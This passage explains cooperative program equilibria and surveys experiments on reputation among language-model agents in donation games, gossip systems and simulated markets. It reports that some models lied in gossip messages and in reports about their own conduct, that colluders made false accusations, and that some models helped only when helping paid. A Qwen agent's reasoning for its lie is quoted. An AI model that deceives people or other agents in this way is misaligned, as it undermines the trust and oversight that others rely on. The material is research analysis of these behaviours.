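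The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In the donation game, two players who both submit it earn 2 each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 0. Neither has any reason to switch, even though they play only once and nobody else will hear of it. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), this program appeared in work by McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Rubinstein in 1998.

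The result resembles the question of whether to cooperate with an exact copy of oneself. Philosophers disagree about that question because neither copy's choice causes the other's. The answer is less controversial in a program game because one program's code directly affects what the other does. A player who submits a program that cheats therefore causes the other program not to cooperate.

If somebody adds a comment to one of two identical copy-checking programs, the programs no longer match and both defect, even though the comment has no effect on how the program runs. Programs written separately by two honest programmers would never cooperate.

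Later programs respond to what the other program will do rather than how it is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots can each find such a proof, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Here, the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If it were provable, both would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The theorem then implies that a proof exists. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* extends this kind of argument to programs with limited computing power.

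Caspar Oesterheld proposed another approach, a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, such as 5%. The rest of the time, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. Without the 5%, two such programs would simulate each other forever. With it, the simulations end after 20 steps on average, when one program cooperates outright and each earlier step copies that move. A program that always defects gets help only 5% of the time and earns 0.15 on average, compared with 2 for a cooperator. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) studies such programs more generally.

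Such programs would be of little use if each cooperated only with programs of the same type. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) finds that programs based on proof can cooperate with programs based on simulation.

### What code-reading requires, and whom it rewards

All of this depends on each program seeing the other's true code. An agent could show code that doesn't cheat and run something else. Some computer chips can certify which program they are running, or a trusted third party could run both programs, but the players must then trust the chip's maker or the third party. The owner must also be unable to undo what the program has agreed to. Communities 100 light-years apart would have even less assurance, because each would see only a century-old description of the other.

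Agents must also be willing to let others read them. A company with good intentions may refuse because a competitor could copy its software or a hostile reader could find a flaw to exploit. A program that requires proof of cooperation will still treat the refusal like proof of bad intentions. The reader also has to understand the code. Proofs about short programs are possible, but nobody can currently prove much about what a large neural network will do.

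Where these conditions hold, opportunists lose the advantage they have elsewhere. They have no hidden rounds in which to cheat, and their code shows any plan to defect at the last moment. A program that keeps its agreements then earns as much as any other, even in a single encounter.

But code-reading rewards conditional cooperation, which need not involve scruples. An owner who cares only about money would submit FairBot because it earns 2 instead of 0. Some programs also exploit agents that cooperate unconditionally. PrudentBot, for example, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot, but it earns 3 by defecting against a program that always cooperates. The philosopher Peter Danielson made a related point about Gauthier's theory in 1992. In his simulated contests, agents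 that exploited unconditional cooperators did better than constrained maximizers, which cooperated with them.

Program equilibria can also be unfair. Tennenholtz proved that they can support a wide range of outcomes in which each player does at least as well as it could guarantee for itself. In the donation game, one program could always help while the other helps only half the time. The first player would earn 0.5 and the second 2.5, but the first would have no reason to withdraw, since it would then earn 0. The programs also don't have to protect outsiders, and two of them could cooperate just as reliably in overcharging a third party.

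## Reputation experiments with AI agents

AI agents that cannot read one another's code have to judge one another much as people do, by what they see and what others report. Researchers have tested whether agents judged this way benefit from behaving well, mostly with language models playing the donation game or similar games.

### An early donation game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play a donation game over ten generations. Each group ran on a single model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. Each agent started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, donors decided how much to give up, and recipients got twice that amount. A donor could see what share of its holdings the recipient had last given away, what share the recipient of that gift had given before that, and so on for up to three steps.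 After each generation, the six richest agents survived, and six new ones wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'.

Claude's groups became richer over the generations in three of five runs, and no other model's groups did so as reliably. In those three runs, agents gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their holdings in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group needs a minimum of early generosity, although five runs are too few to establish this. GPT-4o's groups became slightly poorer in all five runs, and several of Gemini's improved before cooperation collapsed.

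The researchers also checked whether the more generous agents survived. Survivors had given more than the agents that were replaced in six generations of the best Claude run and two generations of the best GPT-4o run. Visible generosity can therefore help an agent survive among agents that reward it. But donors could not give or withhold anything in secret, so the experiment did not test scruples that nobody sees.

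In another version, donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's agents did this in only 0.06% of encounters, and their groups ended up richer than they did without the option. Gemini's agents did it in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

### Gossip among self-interested agents

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested eight newer models with ALIGN, a system in which agents gossip about one another. They classed four as chat models and four as reasoning models, which are better at working through a problem before answering.

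In their main game, nine agents took turns as donor and recipient. Helping took 1 from the donor and gave 5 to the recipient. The game ran for 36 rounds with one pair in each, so every pair met exactly once and direct reciprocity was impossible. Each agent was a donor four times and a recipient four times, so an agent in a fully cooperative group earned 4 × 5 − 4 × 1 = 16.

Only the recipient saw what the donor did. In the gossip version, the recipient then posted a message that all agents could read for the rest of the game. The recipient had to choose one of five tones for the message: praise, neutral comment, mockery, complaint or harsh criticism. The instructions described each agent as rational, far-sighted and interested only in its own payoff.

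Zhu and colleagues worked out when such an agent should help. Let γ be the value of a payoff one round from now as a fraction of the same payoff today. If an agent alternates between giving and receiving, and everyone stops helping agents that have ever refused, then helping from now on is worth

−1 + 5γ − γ² + 5γ³ − … = (5γ − 1)/(1 − γ²)

Refusing to help is worth 0, since nobody helps the agent again. Helping is therefore the better choice if γ is above c/b = 0.2, the same threshold as in the earlier models. It is worth 2 at γ = 0.5 and about −0.5 at γ = 0.1.

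Helping can benefit the donor only if gossip is honest, so that future donors learn of a refusal, and the game has no known last round. Even then, everyone refusing to help is also a stable outcome, so the researchers could not predict from theory alone what the models would do.

The table shows how often donors helped. The value of γ was 0.99 except in the last column, where it was 0.1.

| Model | No gossip, no known end | Gossip, no known end | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, future worth little |
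|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat models** | | | | |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| **Reasoning models** | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |

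DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini followed the incentives almost perfectly, helping when a good reputation was worth having and hardly ever otherwise. An opportunist would do the same, and under the gossip system this behavior earned nearly the most a cooperative group could get. GPT-4o Mini, by contrast, kept helping even when the game had a known last round or gave it little reason to care about the future.

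Chat and reasoning models do not differ as consistently as these examples suggest. DeepSeek-V3.1 offers the cleanest comparison because it can run in either mode. In both modes, it refused to help when there was no gossip or when the last round was known. Its chat mode clearly departed from the incentives only when future payoffs counted for little. Kimi-K2-Instruct still helped about half the time in that case, although Zhu and colleagues classify it as a reasoning model. Each figure is an average of five runs, and some runs differed widely.

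In *Corrupted by reasoning* (2025), Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that reasoning models tend to free-ride on others' contributions to a public good. The gossip results suggest that better reasoning can also increase cooperation if reputation makes cooperation profitable.

The newer models reached high cooperation within a single game, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet's groups built it up over several generations. But the games differ too much to attribute this difference to the models alone. In the later game, help was worth five times what the donor gave up, compared with twice in the earlier one. GPT-4o's groups also failed to build cooperation in the earlier game, while the smaller GPT-4o Mini cooperated almost fully in the later one. The rules and instructions may therefore matter as much as the model.

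The agents in the table also received advice on how to reason about equilibria. The best reasoners evidently did not need it, since DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini both helped every time without it in the open-ended game with gossip. Without the advice, Kimi-K2-Instruct's rate of helping fell from 73% to 46% and LLaMA 4 Maverick's from 94% to 58%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rose from 60% to 91%.

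### Whether unconditional helpers earned more

When the last round was known, GPT-4o Mini's agents each earned about 14.8 after discounting, while the four reasoning models earned between 0 and 0.3. GPT-4o Mini's agents seem to have earned more because they acted on scruple rather than calculation.

However, every agent in these groups ran on the same model. GPT-4o Mini's agents did well because they met only other helpful agents. If one of them had always refused and the others had kept helping it, it would have earned 4 × 5 = 20 before discounting, compared with 16 for helping.

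GPT-4o Mini was also probably not scrupulous. It helped in 36% of cases when nobody else would hear about its choice and in 99% when the recipient could post a message. In a second game, where both agents in a pair chose at the same time, it helped 91% of the time without gossip. Whether it helped depended on the situation, but not always on whether helping benefited it.

None of these results shows a scrupulous agent earning more than an opportunist in the same group. The main gossip experiments were unlikely to show this, because the recipient saw every refusal and could report it. An opportunist could not cheat unseen, so it had an incentive to act like a scrupulous agent until the end. A fair test would put both kinds of agent in one group, hide some of their actions, and let the other agents decide whom to trust when actions are hidden.

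### Defectors, colluders and liars

Zhu and colleagues then added an agent that always refused to help and never posted messages. The others helped it less and less as complaints about it accumulated, so the agents could use gossip to identify an open cheat. But the experiment didn't test the main weakness of image scoring, which is that refusing to help a cheat can damage the refuser's own reputation. Only recipients could post messages, and this cheat never did, so nobody reported the agents who refused to help it.

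A harder test included two colluders who always refused to help, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the colluders. The regular agents compared the accusations with their own experience and with other messages, and helped the colluders less. Honest agents can outnumber two liars in a small group more easily than the hundreds of false identities that one cheat could create online.

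Some regular agents also posted false messages without being told to. One running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused. One running on Qwen3-235B-Instruct condemned a donor for a refusal that never happened. Cooperation often continued despite the false messages, but with some models it was much lower when donors could also report on themselves.

| Model | Helped, recipient reports only | Helped, donor also reports | Donors' reports that were true |
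|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 0% | 36% |

The other three models helped at least 71% of the time and told the truth in at least 88% of their reports. Zhu and colleagues therefore call the system robust for most models. That is fair, but cooperation largely collapsed in three of the eight once donors could give their own account. A Qwen agent explained that the recipient would contradict its lie, but that readers might not know in the first round whom to believe.

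The researchers call such lying short-sighted because the models that lied most earned least. Here too, each group contained only one model. Liars do badly in a group of liars because nobody helps anyone, but one liar among honest agents might do much better.

### What honest sellers earned

The same researchers simulated a market with six sellers and six buyers. Its payoffs match those in Cripps and colleagues' example of a firm and its customers. A seller could offer high or low quality, and a buyer could trust the seller with a customized order, place a safer standard order, or refuse to buy. Buyers could post reviews. The paper describes buyers as selecting a seller, but according to the instructions, the game matched buyers with sellers, so buyers could only accept or refuse.

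Honest sellers earn 2 from a trusting buyer and nothing from a cautious one, so more than half of buyers must trust them for their average to exceed the 1 they would earn in a market without trust. The table shows sellers' average earnings per round for four of the models.

| Model | High quality, with reviews | Trusting buyers, with reviews | Earnings without reviews | Earnings with reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
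| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 99% | 95% | 1.06 | 1.91 |
| o4-mini | 83% | 72% | 0.72 | 1.61 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 80% | 35% | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 99% | 38% | 1.05 | 0.76 |

Kimi's sellers were as honest as DeepSeek's but earned less than half as much, because Kimi's buyers seldom trusted them. Buyers earned more with reviews than without them for all eight models, but sellers did so for only four. Some of the sellers' losses could be due to chance. Still, if buyers stay cautious, a review system can make sellers behave better without rewarding them for it.

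### When models judge reputations

An agent's reward also depends on what its judges approve of. Wei and colleagues propose a theory of group reputation in which a good agent should stop contributing if even one other member is bad. They told GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro what one player had done in their three-player game and what reputations all three players had, then asked the models to label the act good or bad. They called the two possible acts X and Y so that words like "cooperate" would not influence the answer, and repeated each question 50 times.

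When given only the rules of the game, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every situation, much as an observer using image scoring would. The researchers then tried two kinds of guidance. In one, they described what the leading eight rules have in common. In the other, they explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation and resist free riders, and that withholding could be acceptable. Both kinds made the models more willing to approve of withholding when the other two players were both bad. When only one of them was bad, the models still approved of it in only a minority of cases.

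Wei and colleagues call the models "overly forgiving". The models do forgive cheats, but they are harsh towards an agent that stops contributing to a pot it shares with a cheat.

The claim that these judgments would let free riders spread comes from the theory, since no agents played the game under the models' verdicts. Agents in a working system might also see explanations and past messages that could change the verdicts. In ALIGN, reasoning models mostly criticized refusals, while chat models mostly made neutral comments. Such criticism is useful against cheats, but would be unfair to an agent that had refused to help a cheat.

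### Agents that choose their partners

In the gossip games, the experimenters decided who met whom. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, let language-model agents decide which other agents to stay connected to. After each encounter, an agent described the other's reputation in words, gave it a score from −1 to 1, and chose whether to keep or cut the link. It could also gossip about the other agent.

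The researchers tested the reputation system in a prisoner's dilemma, a scheme for sharing resources and a trust game. Cooperation lasted in all three with the system, but without it the agents exploited one another until cooperation broke down. Agents with good reputations formed close clusters and cut off those that exploited others. But Zhu and colleagues object that some of the agents were altruistic from the start. If so, the system may have helped altruists find one another without making cooperation attractive to selfish agents.

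Gossip could harm an agent in this network more than it could help, because a listener could cut its link to an agent it had already met but could not form a link with a stranger who had been praised. The agents also preferred to pass on praise, which may make a community slow to notice cheats. Kamei and Putterman found the opposite preference among people, who paid to report defectors but rarely to report cooperators.

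Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2020), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error, to maximize only their own payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. The agents could choose partners based on how others had played before. They learned to retaliate against defectors and cooperate with the rest. This supports the theory of partner choice, but the agents again learned to cooperate out of self-interest.

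In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) had reinforcement learners rate one another and average their ratings with their neighbors'. If one agent rates a cheater at −1 and its four neighbors, which have never encountered the cheater, rate it at 0, all five end up at −0.2. Averaging gives four more agents a negative rating of the cheater, but makes the first agent's rating less negative.

One of Wu's games is Harvest, in which agents gather apples that stop growing back if they pick an area bare. In earlier research, agents learned to conserve apples mainly by temporarily removing rivals from the game. Agents whose reputations spread by gossip gathered more apples and behaved more peacefully. But each agent's reputation was part of the reward it learned to maximize, so the experiment shows how agents behave when a good reputation is itself rewarding, not that other agents would reward them for having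 one.

In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Yaomin Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 975 participants, who chose partners from groups of humans and language-model bots. The bots treated others better than the humans did, but participants did not favor them when they were unlabeled. When the bots were labeled, participants avoided them at first, then came to prefer them as they learned how each kind of partner behaved. The bots' good conduct was therefore rewarded only when participants could attribute it to them. Because the label identified a kind of agent rather than an individual, a dishonest bot could have benefited from the other bots' reputation.

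AI agents may ignore quality when they choose partners. Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) built a simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace*, in which AI agents shopped for customers and other agents sold for businesses. The shopping agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a quick response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer. An honest seller in such a market gains little from a good record if a rival answers first.

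### How much the experiments can tell

Agents in the gossip experiments were told to care only about their own payoffs, so a reasoning model that behaved like an opportunist was partly following instructions. The result shows that such a model can work out when honesty benefits it, but not how it would act for an owner who asked it to sell a used car and said nothing about selfishness.

Models may also have learned these games in training. The donation game and the prisoner's dilemma appear throughout the academic literature, and Vallinder and Hughes warn that particular games may be overrepresented in one model's training data. A model trained on the standard solution can reproduce it without having any general tendency to protect its reputation. The simulated market and the trust game are better tests in this respect, and their results were more uneven. In the trust game, for example, gossip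 raised DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner's investment from 0% to 70% of its money, but Kimi-K2-Instruct invested nothing with or without gossip.

The games were also short, and the groups small. Nine agents can read every message about one another, which is impossible in a market of millions. The open-ended gossip game also had contradictory rules. It was supposed to continue indefinitely, but no pair could meet twice, and nine agents run out of new pairs after 36 rounds. An agent that counted the names in the messages could have worked out that the game had to end, and so stopped helping.

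The experimenters also gave each agent one name for the whole game. No agent could return under a new name after cheating, sell its record or run copies of itself. The experiments therefore did not test the gossip systems against the easiest way for a real software agent to escape a bad reputation.
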